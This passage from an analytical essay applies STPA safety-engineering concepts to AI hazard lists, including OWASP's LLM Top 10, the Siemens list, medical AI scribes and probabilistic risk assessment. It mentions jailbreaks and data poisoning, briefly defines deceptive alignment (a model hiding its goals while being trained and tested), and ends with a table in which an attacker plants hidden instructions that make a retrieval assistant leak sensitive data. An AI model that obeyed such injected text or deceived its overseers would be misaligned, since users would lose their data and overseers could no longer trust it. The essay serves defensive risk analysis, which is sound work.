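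Leveson and Thomas treat attacks as causes of a hazard in their aircraft examples. In one, an automatic brake controller does not brake after landing because it has received no signal that the aircraft has touched down. The wheels may be hydroplaning, a crosswind may have produced conflicting readings, or a sensor may have failed. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could affect the signal. An adversary could, for example, fake the wheel speed, delay or block the signal, or cut the power to the sensors. Leveson and Thomas include these causes in the same scenario as hydroplaning, and the hazard is still insufficient deceleration on landing.

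"The model is vulnerable to jailbreaks" is better wording than "jailbreak" because it describes a lasting condition, which the developer can change and would like to prevent. But it still describes only one component and one mechanism, and the vulnerability and the hazard can each exist without the other. If a separate program screens every answer before the user sees it, a jailbreak can succeed against the model without the service giving out harmful instructions. And a model that resists every known jailbreak could still give out those instructions in answer to a plain question that its developer forgot to cover.

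OWASP's own advice on prompt injection favours controlling the hazardous state. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP tells developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly recommends assuming that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled". For example, a limit on which records an agent may delete works whether an attacker fooled the agent or the agent misunderstood its owner.

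### What OWASP calls its entries

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) describes the current edition, published in August, as a guide to the "most critical security risks". OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which matches entries from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, calls the entries "security risks" in one sentence and "51 GenAI vulnerabilities" in the next. The previous edition's entry on prompt injection, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, opens by defining a "Prompt Injection Vulnerability". That phrase combines two causes, because a vulnerability is a weakness that exists whether or not anyone exploits it, and an injection is an event.

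OWASP doesn't use the word "hazard" in its announcement or its summary of the list, so it hasn't mislabelled any causes as hazards. But the ten entries, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives in full, are of several types. Prompt injection and data and model poisoning are mainly attacks. Supply chain risks, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling are flaws in parts of the application or in what suppliers provide. Sensitive information disclosure is close to one of Leveson and Thomas's sample losses, the loss of sensitive information, and hidden context exposure may be a narrower version of that disclosure. Misinformation is an error in the output, and OWASP gives hallucination as one of its causes.

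Two entries come close to being hazards. "Excessive agency" means that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, and "unbounded consumption" means that it allows excessive and uncontrolled use of the model. Both are conditions of the whole application that its developers can prevent.

A security team can use a mixed list like this to decide where to start. But a company that copied its ten entries into a list of hazards would often count the same danger twice, because one entry, prompt injection, can lead to another, sensitive information disclosure.

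The types may also help explain an oddity in the ranking. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, but OWASP found that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That's plausible, but another possible reason is that someone who discovers leaked data can report the leak without learning how it happened. The entries that OWASP or its supporters describe as well supported by incidents are all conditions or results: information disclosure, excessive agency and misinformation. Incident records may capture causes less well, though a handful of entries can't settle this.

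### The 24 "AI hazards" from Siemens and TU Munich

OWASP avoids the word "hazard", but researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich use it for causes. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) presents a process for managing the root causes of AI risks, which it calls AI hazards. The researchers judged that neither Guide 51's definition of a hazard nor the one for road vehicles could be applied directly to AI. They started from a system's "intended functionality", meaning what its designers want it to do, which can include treating different groups of people equally. They defined AI hazards as "the underlying causes for the inability to uphold the intended functionality".

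Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that recognises light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. They call the uneven recognition an AI risk. The possible hazards, in their terms, are biased training data, a badly chosen loss function (the measure of error that training tries to minimise) and badly chosen performance measures. An STPA analyst would call all of these causes and the uneven recognition a failure mode. For that analyst, the hazard would be that the car comes too close to a pedestrian. Schnitzer and colleagues separate the steps, but they use "hazard" for an earlier one.

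Their list has 24 entries. Each has a code for the stages of development at which it can arise, from scoping to maintenance, another for whether it concerns the AI software or the wider application, and a third for its "mode", which indicates how to treat it. Eleven entries are technical, so developers can usually measure them. Ten are procedural, meaning they come from people's decisions and call for documentation and review. The other three, which include bias and privacy, are socio-technical, and measuring them also requires social judgement.

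The table sorts the entries by STPA's types instead.

| Type | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: a decision or omission during development | 8 | Inadequate specification of the operating conditions; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; missing hardware requirements; untrustworthy data source; lack of data understanding; inappropriate data splitting; poor model design choices |
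| Cause: a flaw in the application's design | 2 | Inappropriate degree of automation; inappropriate degree of transparency to end users |
| Cause: a flaw in the data | 4 | Discriminative data bias; incorrect labels; insufficient data representation; problems of synthetic data |
| Cause: an attack | 1 | Data poisoning |
| Cause: a weakness or failure mode of the model | 5 | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; unreliability in corner cases; lack of robustness; uncertainty concerns |
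| Cause: a mismatch with the operating environment, or a change in it | 3 | Operational data issues; data drift; concept drift |
| Loss | 1 | Harming users' data privacy |

None of the 24 is clearly a hazard in STPA's sense. The two entries about automation and transparency come closest, because they concern the application as a whole. But "inappropriate", like "unsafe", doesn't specify what designers must avoid, in this case which degree of automation. The privacy entry names a loss, although its description is mostly about using personal data for training, which would be a cause. Some of the other classifications are debatable too. Overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data, could count as a flaw of the model or as something that went wrong in training it.

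The causes also differ in how directly they lead to failures. An untrustworthy data source can supply incorrect labels, and a poor choice of model can produce overfitting, which makes the model unreliable in unusual cases. Insufficient documentation doesn't directly cause any of these problems, since a badly documented model can work perfectly. Schnitzer and colleagues include it because documentation helps developers improve their process and lets others audit it. That's a good reason to check documentation, but such an indirect role makes the entry an awkward fit even for their own definition.

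### Treating causes in a power grid

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate their process with a system for detecting high-impedance ground faults, in which a small current escapes from a power line to the ground. These faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to identify. A neural network analyzes voltage and current measurements and, when it detects a fault, alerts a person, who decides what to do.

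The case study simulates the process. Schnitzer and colleagues interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours over three sessions, and worked through four of the 24 entries. They describe the tests and remedies a team would use but report no measurements from them.

Schnitzer and colleagues ruled out discriminative data bias because the data consisted only of voltage and current readings. This is a sensible judgement about the data, but it doesn't establish that the system would protect everyone equally well. In discussing data drift, they point out that temperature and humidity vary between grids, so the system might not perform equally well in all of them. A town whose grid differs from the one in the training data could get worse protection than its neighbours, even though the data contain no information about people.

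For robustness, the team judged an attack with manipulated inputs extremely unlikely because it would take so much effort, so they concentrated on noisy measurements. They would test the network on artificially disturbed data and set a limit on how much its performance could fall. If it fell further, they would retrain the network on such data and then check its overall performance, since greater robustness can reduce accuracy.

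The remedy for lack of transparency is a dashboard that shows the user the data behind each fault the network reports. But specialists struggle to identify faults in this kind of data, so the user may not be able to tell whether the network is right. The dashboard also gives no help when the network misses a fault, which is the case most likely to end in a wildfire.

Data drift occurs when the data a system receives in use move away from its training data. The proposed treatment is to compare the two regularly and retrain the network if they differ too much.

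A team that treated all 24 causes successfully would have good evidence about the network and probably a better network. But it would not yet have shown that it had prevented the hazard that matters for wildfires, which is power lines staying live with undetected faults. A sensor might come loose, an alert might reach an empty control room, or an operator who has seen dozens of false alarms might ignore a real one. Only five of the 24 causes concern the wider application, and none of the five clearly covers all of these cases.

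The team also needs to know the hazards before it can decide when a cause is under control. A more sensitive network would catch more faults, but it would probably also raise more false alarms, and a needless shutdown cuts off people's electricity. Schnitzer and colleagues recognise that limits depend on consequences, noting that a missed case matters more in medical diagnosis than in sorting job applications. But their list has no place to record that an undetected fault and an unnecessary shutdown are both hazards, and that reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of the other.

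The four hours of interviews in Schnitzer and colleagues' case study show that people on a real project could follow the framework's process, and that it makes them give reasons for dropping an entry, which is useful. The interviews can't support the paper's conclusion that the framework is effective in managing AI hazards.

### From "AI hazards" to "AI safety concerns"

In a later paper, *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) call much the same issues "AI safety concerns", and note that an earlier list called them AI hazards. They define a concern as an AI-specific underlying issue that may harm the safety of a system. The new term is clearer because it leaves "hazard" free for the dangerous states the concerns may lead to.

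The 2024 method also makes causes easier to check. Its example is a driverless regional train with a component that finds the track in camera images. The component learns from images in which people have marked the track, but one annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. In the 2023 list, this would come under "incorrect data labels". The 2024 method breaks the concern down into requirements that are either met or not met. For example, a human inspector must have reviewed more than a set percentage of the labels. Developers must also compare a model trained on accurate labels with one trained on deliberately corrupted labels, and the difference in performance must stay below a set limit.

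Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that their example measurements are enough to show that the concerns are absent. They also warn that fixed limits for one component could create false confidence, because its effect on the whole system may be unclear. They want a team of safety, AI and domain experts to judge the evidence together. That is sensible, but the experts also need to know which dangerous states of the train they are judging it against. The table that Schnitzer and colleagues recommend has columns for the concern, the stage of development, the requirement, the measure and the component. Adding a column for the hazard would supply this information.

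### The case for lists of causes

Lists of causes are still useful, mainly because developers don't write a neural network's behaviour directly. The network learns it from large amounts of data. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that it would take an impractical number of test cases to be confident about a system's behaviour. If developers can't confirm by testing that a train will never miss an obstacle, evidence about the labels, data and design is some of the best they can get.

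Some causes also have to be caught early. Developers normally set aside part of their data for a final test. If they also train on it, the test results will look better than they should, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem. "Inappropriate data splitting" is therefore a useful entry for someone preparing data. "Train doesn't stop before an obstacle" is a much better example of a hazard, but it gives that person little idea of what to do.

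A list of causes can also show who should act. A developer can deal with overfitting, but choosing the right degree of automation takes people who know how the application will be used. A team can also use the list to discard irrelevant entries quickly, as long as it records its reasons.

### The case against starting with causes

One objection to listing causes as hazards is that an analyst can nearly always find another cause behind each one. Labels may be wrong because the annotators misunderstood the guidelines, which were unclear because the project was late and somebody wrote them in a hurry. Schnitzer and colleagues called their 24 entries an initial list and planned to extend it, and in 2024 they advised teams to add new concerns as they discover them. That's good advice for a checklist, but working through an open-ended list never shows that every cause is under control. A hazard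 list can also be incomplete, but it is much shorter, and reviewers can check it against the losses.

The other objection is that naming causes early makes the unnamed ones easier to miss. Even in the later step of STPA, where analysts do look for causes, Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list individual factors, such as "wheel speed sensor failure" or "loss of power". Analysts who do this easily overlook how factors combine and end up considering only single failures.

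Another of their brake examples shows what such a list would miss. After landing, an aircraft's anti-skid system can make the measured wheel speed drop briefly to zero. The brake controller then registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. The sensor and the anti-skid system are both working correctly. The danger comes from how the controller interprets a correct signal, so an engineer checking for "wheel speed sensor failure" could test the sensor, find no fault and miss the problem.

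Leveson and Thomas instead ask analysts to write "loss scenarios", which describe how causal factors lead to an unsafe action and then to a hazard. Earlier STPA material used "hazard causal factors". Shigeru Kanemoto, who ran a committee on Leveson's accident model at Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, explains the change in JASA's *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由* (roughly, "Why STPA analysis moved from hazard causal factors to loss scenarios", 2025). He recalls Leveson telling an audience in Japan in 2015 that the older phrase was a mistake because it led people to treat the causes of accidents as a checklist. This is one person's memory of a discussion ten years earlier, but it fits the warning that Leveson and Thomas published in 2018.

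Kanemoto illustrates the point with a passage from Leveson's textbook on two space shuttle accidents. The failure of a seal called an O-ring led directly to the loss of Challenger in 1986, but poor decisions, political and economic pressure, weak reporting of problems and an ineffective safety programme also contributed. Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its wing. The direct cause was different, but many of the underlying causes were similar. Checking "O-ring failure" off a hazard list would have dealt with one cause and left the others in place.

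STPA has lists of causes too, as a defender of the Siemens list could fairly point out. Leveson and Thomas suggest many factors for analysts to consider, including power failures, delayed signals and flawed instructions. But analysts use these suggestions after they have identified a hazard and an unsafe action, to help explain how the action could come about. Kanemoto's committee renamed its own list of factors from "guide words" to "hint words" after Leveson's comment.

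The Siemens entries could serve as hints in the same way. The power grid team would start with "power line stays live with an undetected fault" and ask how each entry could contribute. It might then write a scenario in which the utility installs the detector in a more humid region than the one its training data came from, faults there produce readings the network doesn't recognise, and nobody checks for drift until the next scheduled comparison, months later. This combines data drift, insufficient data representation and a decision about how often to check, each of which might have looked tolerable on its own.

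## Failure modes listed as hazards: hallucination and other model errors

Jailbreaks and poisoned data come from attackers, and bad labels come from developers. Many other entries on AI hazard lists are failure modes, or mistakes that the model makes in ordinary use. For example, a chatbot may present an invented court case as real, or a speech recogniser may mishear the name of a drug. "Hallucination" is probably the best-known failure mode and the hardest to take off a hazard list, because a false statement can get someone killed.

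### How engineers list failure modes

The standard method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts go through the parts or functions of a product, ask how each could fail, and record how the failure would affect the rest of the product. For a car's hydraulic brake line, one failure mode is a rupture, and its effect is a loss of brake pressure. In many versions, analysts also score each failure mode on how severe its effect would be, how often they expect it, and how likely it is to go unnoticed. They multiply the three scores and deal with the highest results first.

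The method also works for AI products. An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the notes. Suppose analysts score two of its failure modes from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and the chance of going unnoticed, then multiply the three scores. Misspelling a street name might score 1, 9 and 2, which gives 18. Adding a drug allergy that nobody mentioned might score 8, 2 and 7, which gives 112. The team should work on the allergies first, even though the scribe misspells streets far more often.

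Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a related method from the process industries, helps analysts find failure modes they might otherwise miss. They apply a fixed set of guide words to a normal feature of the process, such as the flow of fluid in a pipe. For a scribe's notes, "as well as" suggests an allergy that nobody mentioned, "part of" suggests a real allergy that the scribe omits, and "where else" suggests an allergy entered in another patient's record. An entry that just reads "hallucination" covers only the added allergy.

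### Failures without hazards, and hazards without failures

Failure modes and hazards overlap, which is one reason people confuse them. *What is System Safety?*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with three examples from cars. A ruptured brake line is a failure and is dangerous. A fuel injection fault is also a failure, but usually the engine just produces less power than the driver expects. A car going too fast for the conditions is dangerous although nothing in it has failed.

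The chapter defines a hazard as a set of circumstances that precedes an accident, so it counts the ruptured brake line as a hazard. In STPA, the rupture would be a cause. But both approaches separate whether something has failed from whether it is dangerous. Quality-control engineers mostly look at failures, because they want a product to provide all its functions as much of the time as possible. Safety engineers care about failures that could hurt someone, and about dangers that are part of normal operation.

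AI products can also fail harmlessly or be dangerous without failing. A chatbot that gets the year of a film wrong has failed, though the error rarely matters. Suppose a hospital's assistant is specified to find the most relevant guideline and summarise it accurately. It does so, but the guideline is years old and the safe dose has since changed. The assistant has met its specification but shows a nurse a dangerous dose. The answer would pass a test for hallucinations because it matches its source.

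### "Hallucination" at IBM and "confabulation" at NIST

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is a catalogue that companies use to decide which AI risks to manage. It groups risks by whether they originate in the input, in inference (when the model runs), in the output, or outside the technology. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the entry for "hallucination", a failure mode that IBM files under output. The entry describes hallucinations as "factually inaccurate or untruthful content" relative to the model's training data or input.

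The rest of the entry describes what hallucination can lead to. False outputs can "mislead users and be incorporated into downstream artifacts", and they can harm the model's owners and users. A document that people rely on and that contains a false statement is close to a hazard, and the harm is a loss. The entry therefore covers the whole sequence from failure mode to loss, but it is named after the failure mode. If a company copies only the names from the catalogue into its own list, the list will omit the later steps.

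IBM lists two related risks from other catalogues. One is "overreliance", from an older edition of OWASP's Top 10. Overreliance is something people do, so it is a separate cause. A false statement usually does damage only when a reader trusts it too much. The other is "confabulation", which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes among the risks in its generative AI profile (AI 600-1). *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) gives a common definition of confabulation as generating "confidently asserted yet erroneous or misleading content by which users may be misled". Generating the content is a failure mode, and misleading the users is its possible effect.

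IBM and NIST call these entries risks, so, like OWASP, they haven't mislabelled them as hazards. The error occurs when someone moves the entries into a hazard column.

It is debatable whether hallucination is always a failure. Developers train language models to produce likely text, which is often but not always accurate, so in that sense a model that hallucinates is working as trained. Granstedt and colleagues point out that hallucinations can be an advantage when people want new ideas. A novelist might also want an imaginary court case. Hallucination is a failure when it stops a product from doing a particular job, such as recording what a patient said. An entry that doesn't name the job therefore describes neither a failure mode nor a hazard.

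### Why an error rate is a poor measure of danger

If "hallucination" is in the hazard column, the natural way to track it is to measure how often the model hallucinates. In an FMEA, this rate would supply only the frequency score. It doesn't measure how severe the errors are or whether anyone would notice them.

Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration focus mainly on these two missing properties. They define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person using the device, so an obvious error doesn't count, however serious it is. A hallucination is "impactful" if it makes the device worse at its task and "benign" if it has no significant effect.

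Granstedt and colleagues give the example of a CT scan. An AI model reconstructed a detailed image from a version with a quarter of the resolution, and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that were not there. The errors became evident only when the researchers compared the image with one made from the full measurements. A conventional method working from incomplete data produced obvious streaks across its image. They argue that an AI device could therefore lead to worse outcomes for patients even if it makes fewer impactful errors, because clinicians would catch fewer of them. They support this with a mock diagram rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound.

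How believable or impactful a hallucination is depends on who reads it and how they use it. A patient may believe an answer that a doctor would reject at once. A benign hallucination can also become impactful if somebody later uses it to make a decision about care, so a tester who marks an error as harmless may be wrong a year later.

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to measure severity directly. Doshi wrote 200 synthetic patient questions, such as what to do about a missed dose of warfarin, and put them to three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of language models. A program then searched the answers for risky wording, including instructions to start or stop a treatment, statements that a patient must not take something, and advice about urgent care. Doshi set each phrase's weight by hand. An answer's score was the sum of the weights divided by 1 + log(1 + length), so that long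 answers didn't score highly just for being long.

| Share of answers containing | FLAN-T5-small | FLAN-T5-base | FLAN-T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about treatment | 13.5% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Warnings not to take or do something | 27.5% | 7% | 3% |
| Advice on urgency | 0.5% | 2% | 33.5% |
| Mentions of high-risk medicines | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |

The models give different kinds of advice, which a single hallucination rate would not show. Scores also rose substantially when the questions invited advice on managing a condition, so the danger depends on the question as well as the model. Doshi ran the same test on a fourth model, Phi-3-mini. Its average score was 0.36, but a tenth of its answers scored about 0.98 or more, so a minority of answers contained much of the risky wording.

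However, the study does not show that danger can vary independently of error rate, because Doshi didn't measure errors. The paper's case for looking at severity therefore rests more on its argument than on its numbers. In one question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait at home. An answer that sends this patient to an emergency department gets a higher score for urgent wording, although it is good advice. Doshi acknowledges that the method does not assess whether answers are correct or what happens to patients.

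Figures from the UK are more useful here because reviewers checked the answers by hand. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the UK's medical device regulator on a 2025 workshop, compares ordinary GPT-4o with SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions using official guidelines. SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations, meaning answers that could plausibly mislead a clinical decision, in 333 tests. GPT-4o produced six in 80 tests (7.5%). However, 35 of SmartGuideline's responses (10.5%) wrongly stated that it could not answer, although the information was available. GPT-4o never made this error.

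SmartGuideline looks perfect if only hallucinations are counted, but slightly worse than GPT-4o if failures to answer are counted too. Neither count shows which tool is safer. A doctor who reads that the tool can't answer will probably look elsewhere, which is an inconvenience in a clinic and possibly much worse in an emergency. Workshop participants argued that missing information can be as harmful as false information, especially when clinicians don't know that anything is missing. They also called outputs hallucinations if they were true but went beyond the product's intended scope, and a rate that includes such outputs is an even weaker guide to danger.

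### An allergy that nobody has

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a sore knee. An AI scribe drafts the notes and adds that she is allergic to penicillin, which neither of them mentioned. The doctor approves the draft without noticing the error, and the allergy goes into her record. Eight months later she arrives at a hospital with a serious infection that penicillin would treat best. A doctor there reads the record and chooses a less effective antibiotic, and she suffers lasting damage.

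| Link | Type on the practice's hazard list |
|---|---|
| The scribe adds an allergy to the draft | Cause (a failure mode of the scribe) |
| The doctor approves the draft without noticing | Cause |
| The patient's record lists an allergy she does not have | Hazard |
| She develops an infection that penicillin would treat best, and a hospital doctor relies on the record | Worst-case environment |
| She suffers lasting damage | Loss |

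The false record passes all five questions for a hazard. It is a state of the practice's record-keeping as a whole, the practice can control it, it can lead to a loss in some circumstances, it should never occur, and it names no component or mechanism. If the woman never needs penicillin, the entry does her no harm. Granstedt and colleagues would presumably have called the hallucination benign on the day of the knee appointment.

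The hospital doctor's decision counts as part of the environment only because the list belongs to the practice. A hospital group that ran both the scribe and the ward would include the prescribing doctor in its system. It might then choose a later hazard, such as a patient with a serious infection receiving the wrong antibiotic, and treat the false record as a cause.

*What is System Safety?* uses a test of causation that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. One event is a necessary factor in another if the later event would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. The scribe's mistake and the doctor's approval were both necessary factors in the false entry, which was itself a necessary factor in the injury. The test separates causes from coincidences, but analysts still need the system boundary to identify which of the causes is the hazard.

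The false record can also have causes other than the scribe. A receptionist could type the allergy into the wrong patient's file. Or the patient could mistakenly tell the doctor that she is allergic, because she had a rash as a child and her mother blamed the medicine. The scribe would then record her words accurately and the doctor would approve the note, so the record would be false even though every part of the system worked as specified. A list of the scribe's failure modes would miss this case.

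When the entries are inverted into constraints, they differ in how much the practice can do to meet them. "Hallucination" becomes "the model must not hallucinate", and Granstedt and colleagues argue that nobody can fully meet this, because hallucinations are intrinsic to methods based on neural networks. "The record must not list an allergy the patient does not have" is also demanding, but the practice can do a lot to meet it. For example, it could stop the scribe from writing to the allergy list, or have doctors read any new allergy back to the patient and ask what happened when she took the drug.

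A second constraint would require somebody to find any false allergy in the record before anyone prescribes based on it. The prescribing doctor and the pharmacist could both check, but they would probably check the same record. *What is System Safety?* describes the same weakness in a pressure tank with two relief vents, one opened by a computer and the other by an operator. Both depend on one pressure sensor, and if it reads too low, neither vent opens. To get an independent check, somebody has to ask the patient.

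### What the NHS puts in the hazard column

In England, the DCB0129 standard requires suppliers of this kind of software to assess its clinical risks and keep a hazard log. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the practice or hospital that uses the software to do the same for its own setting.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives output errors, system unavailability, integration failures and data loss as examples of "technical risks". Its examples of "clinical hazards" are missing critical information, incorrect information or context, and delayed outputs. Londonwide LMCs' *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice*, advice from the committees that represent London's GPs, lists nearly the same hazards and tells practices to log them with their possible clinical impacts, the controls and a final assessment of risk.

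| Entry | NHS England's group | Type under STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Output errors | Technical risk | Cause: a failure mode of the scribe |
| System unavailability | Technical risk | Cause: a failure mode of the service |
| Integration failures | Technical risk | Cause: a failure mode of the link to the records system |
| Data loss | Technical risk | Unclear: a cause if it leaves gaps in the record, a loss if stakeholders value the data itself |
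| Missing critical information | Clinical hazard | Hazard if it is missing from the record |
| Incorrect information or context | Clinical hazard | Hazard if it is in the record |
| Delayed outputs | Clinical hazard | Cause, unless it means that the record is incomplete when someone needs it |

This classification is better than those in most AI hazard lists. "Output errors" and "incorrect information" could describe the same event, but NHS England puts the product's error in one group and the state that endangers a patient in the other. "Hallucination" appears in neither group. The clinical hazards would also stay the same if a human typist replaced the AI scribe, which is a good sign that they don't depend on one mechanism. Londonwide LMCs have practices record clinical impacts separately, so losses have their own category.

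The hazards are weak because they don't specify where the information is missing or wrong. Londonwide LMCs give the example of key information missing from the transcript. On a practice's list this would be a cause, because the transcript is the scribe's output and a doctor can still correct the note before it reaches the record. "Incorrect information" is also too broad, since it covers both a wrong shoe size and a wrong allergy. A practice would do better to name the few kinds of information on which treatment depends, such as allergies, current medicines and diagnoses.

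Practices keep adding to these logs. One Care's *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in General Practice* (2025), a toolkit from a federation of GP practices in the Bristol area, recommends reviewing the log weekly at first and then at least fortnightly. Wessex LMCs' *System-level and pilot approach to clinical risk management for primary care* (2023) provides a template for hazards that practices discover while piloting a scribe. This is good practice, but staff will mostly report what they see, such as a wrong drug name in a draft. Unless someone works out what state each error could leave the record in, the log will probably fill up with failure modes.

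The rules may also change. NHS England planned to publish hazard log templates in early 2026, and according to NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, a consultation on improving both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

### When a wrong output is itself the hazard

Makers of narrow products can reasonably object to this. Suppose a company sells a calculator that takes a child's age and weight and displays a dose. The company controls the display but not the nurse, the syringe or the child. If the boundary includes only the parts that the designers control, a wrong number on the display is the last dangerous state they can prevent.

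The objection is correct. "The calculator displays a dose above the safe maximum for the child" is a state of the whole product, leads to a loss if a nurse follows it, and must never occur. It does not specify the cause, which could be a bad formula, a hallucinating model or a weight typed in pounds. The Johner Institute's narrower definition of a hazard as misbehaviour at a system's output would give the same result.

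*What is System Safety?* gives the example of a car whose brakes, steering and suspension exchange messages over a shared communications bus. The chapter's table of hazards for the bus includes lost and corrupted messages. If the car is braking while it turns right, the left front suspension may need to stiffen, and the driver could be in danger if the message arrives as "weaken" instead. The corrupted message is a hazard for the engineers who design the bus, but for those who design the car it is one cause of losing control. The chapter adds that the same analysis could be part of an FMEA, so in a system this small a list of failure modes and a list of hazards can look almost identical.

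This doesn't justify listing "hallucination" as a hazard. The calculator's hazard specifies which output is wrong and in which direction, whereas "hallucination" leaves both open. The argument also holds only if the product keeps to a narrow purpose. NHS England warns that users of scribes built on language models may unintentionally get outputs beyond the product's intended purpose. If a doctor asks the scribe to suggest a diagnosis and it does, it could be wrong in many ways that the supplier never considered.

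The supplier of an AI scribe can reasonably list "Draft note contains an allergy that the patient did not report" as a hazard in its own log, because the supplier's control ends at the draft. NHS England requires users to review and approve outputs, but in the worst case a tired doctor approves the note without reading it.

For the practice, the same entry is a cause. One Care tells practices to obtain the supplier's log and use it to inform their own, and Londonwide LMCs tell them to re-evaluate the supplier's assessment rather than adopt it. A practice that copied the supplier's hazard column would list a hazard it can't prevent, since it can't retrain the model. It could also easily leave out the hazard it can prevent, a false allergy in the patient's record. The practice should list the supplier's hazards as causes in its own log.

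## Capabilities and tendencies listed as hazards

Besides failure modes, hazard lists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, often include capabilities. A typical entry is "CBRN capability", the ability to help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other entries are tendencies, which AI researchers call propensities. One of these is deceptive alignment, in which a model has goals its developers would reject but behaves well while they train and test it, so that they don't change it.

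Capabilities and tendencies are harder to classify than jailbreaks or hallucinations because a capability or a hidden goal looks like a state of a system. A jailbreak is an event and a hallucination is an error, so neither looks much like a state.

### Why "CBRN capability" has no fixed type

STPA doesn't classify "aircraft in flight" as a hazard because an aircraft has to fly. Many dangerous capabilities are likewise necessary for a model's purpose. A model that helps researchers design vaccines needs information about how viruses infect cells, and some of that information would also help someone who wanted to make a virus more harmful. If the developers listed this capability as a hazard and inverted it into a safety constraint, the constraint would prohibit something the model needs for vaccine work.

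A company that sells a homework chatbot, by contrast, could reasonably decide that its model should never be able to help grow pathogens, because its users don't need that help. Some developers aim to keep dangerous capabilities out altogether. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites research published by Anthropic on filtering the data that a model first learns from to limit CBRN capabilities. It also cites a template for a "cyber inability argument", in which developers argue that a system is safe because it can't carry out the dangerous task. The same entry can therefore describe normal operation on one company's list and a state to prevent on another's.

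The entry also leaves out who can use the capability. Suppose a government laboratory runs a model for twenty vetted scientists, and a company offers the same model to anyone with an email address. Only the company's version is easy for a poisoner to access. The company has to prevent a state in which its service gives such people usable instructions. The capability is one necessary cause of that state, since a jailbreak can't extract help that the model is unable to give.

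### What "deductive reasoning" is doing in a taxonomy of hazards

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers estimate the likelihood of each chain of events that could lead to an accident, and how bad the result would be. The nuclear and aerospace industries have used the method for decades, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends it to general-purpose models. A table in the paper's appendix, headed as a taxonomy of AI hazards, includes deductive reasoning, moral reasoning, autonomy and multilinguality. These are capabilities, and having one does not by itself make a system dangerous, as with a translation program that works in two languages.

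Wisakanto and colleagues classify deductive reasoning and autonomy as "aspects", meaning characteristics of a system or of the world it affects, rather than as hazards. Their taxonomy has five levels: broad categories, groups, aspects, clusters of hazards and individual AI hazards. The published table stops at aspects. On the project's website, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* also lists 61 aspects as AI hazards, although the taxonomy puts hazards two levels lower, and promises examples of the hazards themselves later. Eighteen of the 61 are areas where harm might occur, such as "bodily structure".

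The aspects are prompts for assessors. In what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis, assessors take one aspect, hold the others constant, and ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached the highest level plausible for the system. For example, an office agent that drafts emails for its owner to check might send them without anyone reading them if it had more autonomy and nothing else changed. The assessors could then write down "agent sends offers that its owner has not approved", which is a reasonable hazard. Used this way, a list of capabilities resembles the hint words that STPA analysts use when they look for causes.

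Assessors also look for two kinds of hazard in each capability. A competence-based hazard arises when a system succeeds at something people don't want, and an incompetence-based hazard arises when it fails at something they do want. For reasoning, a competence-based example is a new scam that steals about $20 million, and an incompetence-based example is a flawed understanding of cause and effect that leads to disastrous decisions in running a nuclear power plant. A list of failure modes would omit the scam, because a model that designs a working scam hasn't failed at the task. "Deductive reasoning" can't itself be a hazard because both strong and weak reasoning can lead to harm, so inverting the entry doesn't produce a constraint.

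### From a capability to a harm

Wisakanto and colleagues describe the path from an aspect to a harm in six elements. Their example is an assistant that looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers. The table adds STPA's types.

| Element | Example | Type under STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base | Normal operation |
| Hazard next to the source aspect | An attacker could supply a document with misleading data or hidden instructions | Cause |
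| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it | Cause |
| Propagation, the way the risk spreads | The assistant retrieves the document during a routine query, which prompts an unintended action | Cause |
| Hazard next to the terminal aspect | The assistant forwards sensitive data to an unauthorised party | Hazard, though very close to the loss |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security, where the harm is a breach of confidentiality | The area in which the loss occurs |

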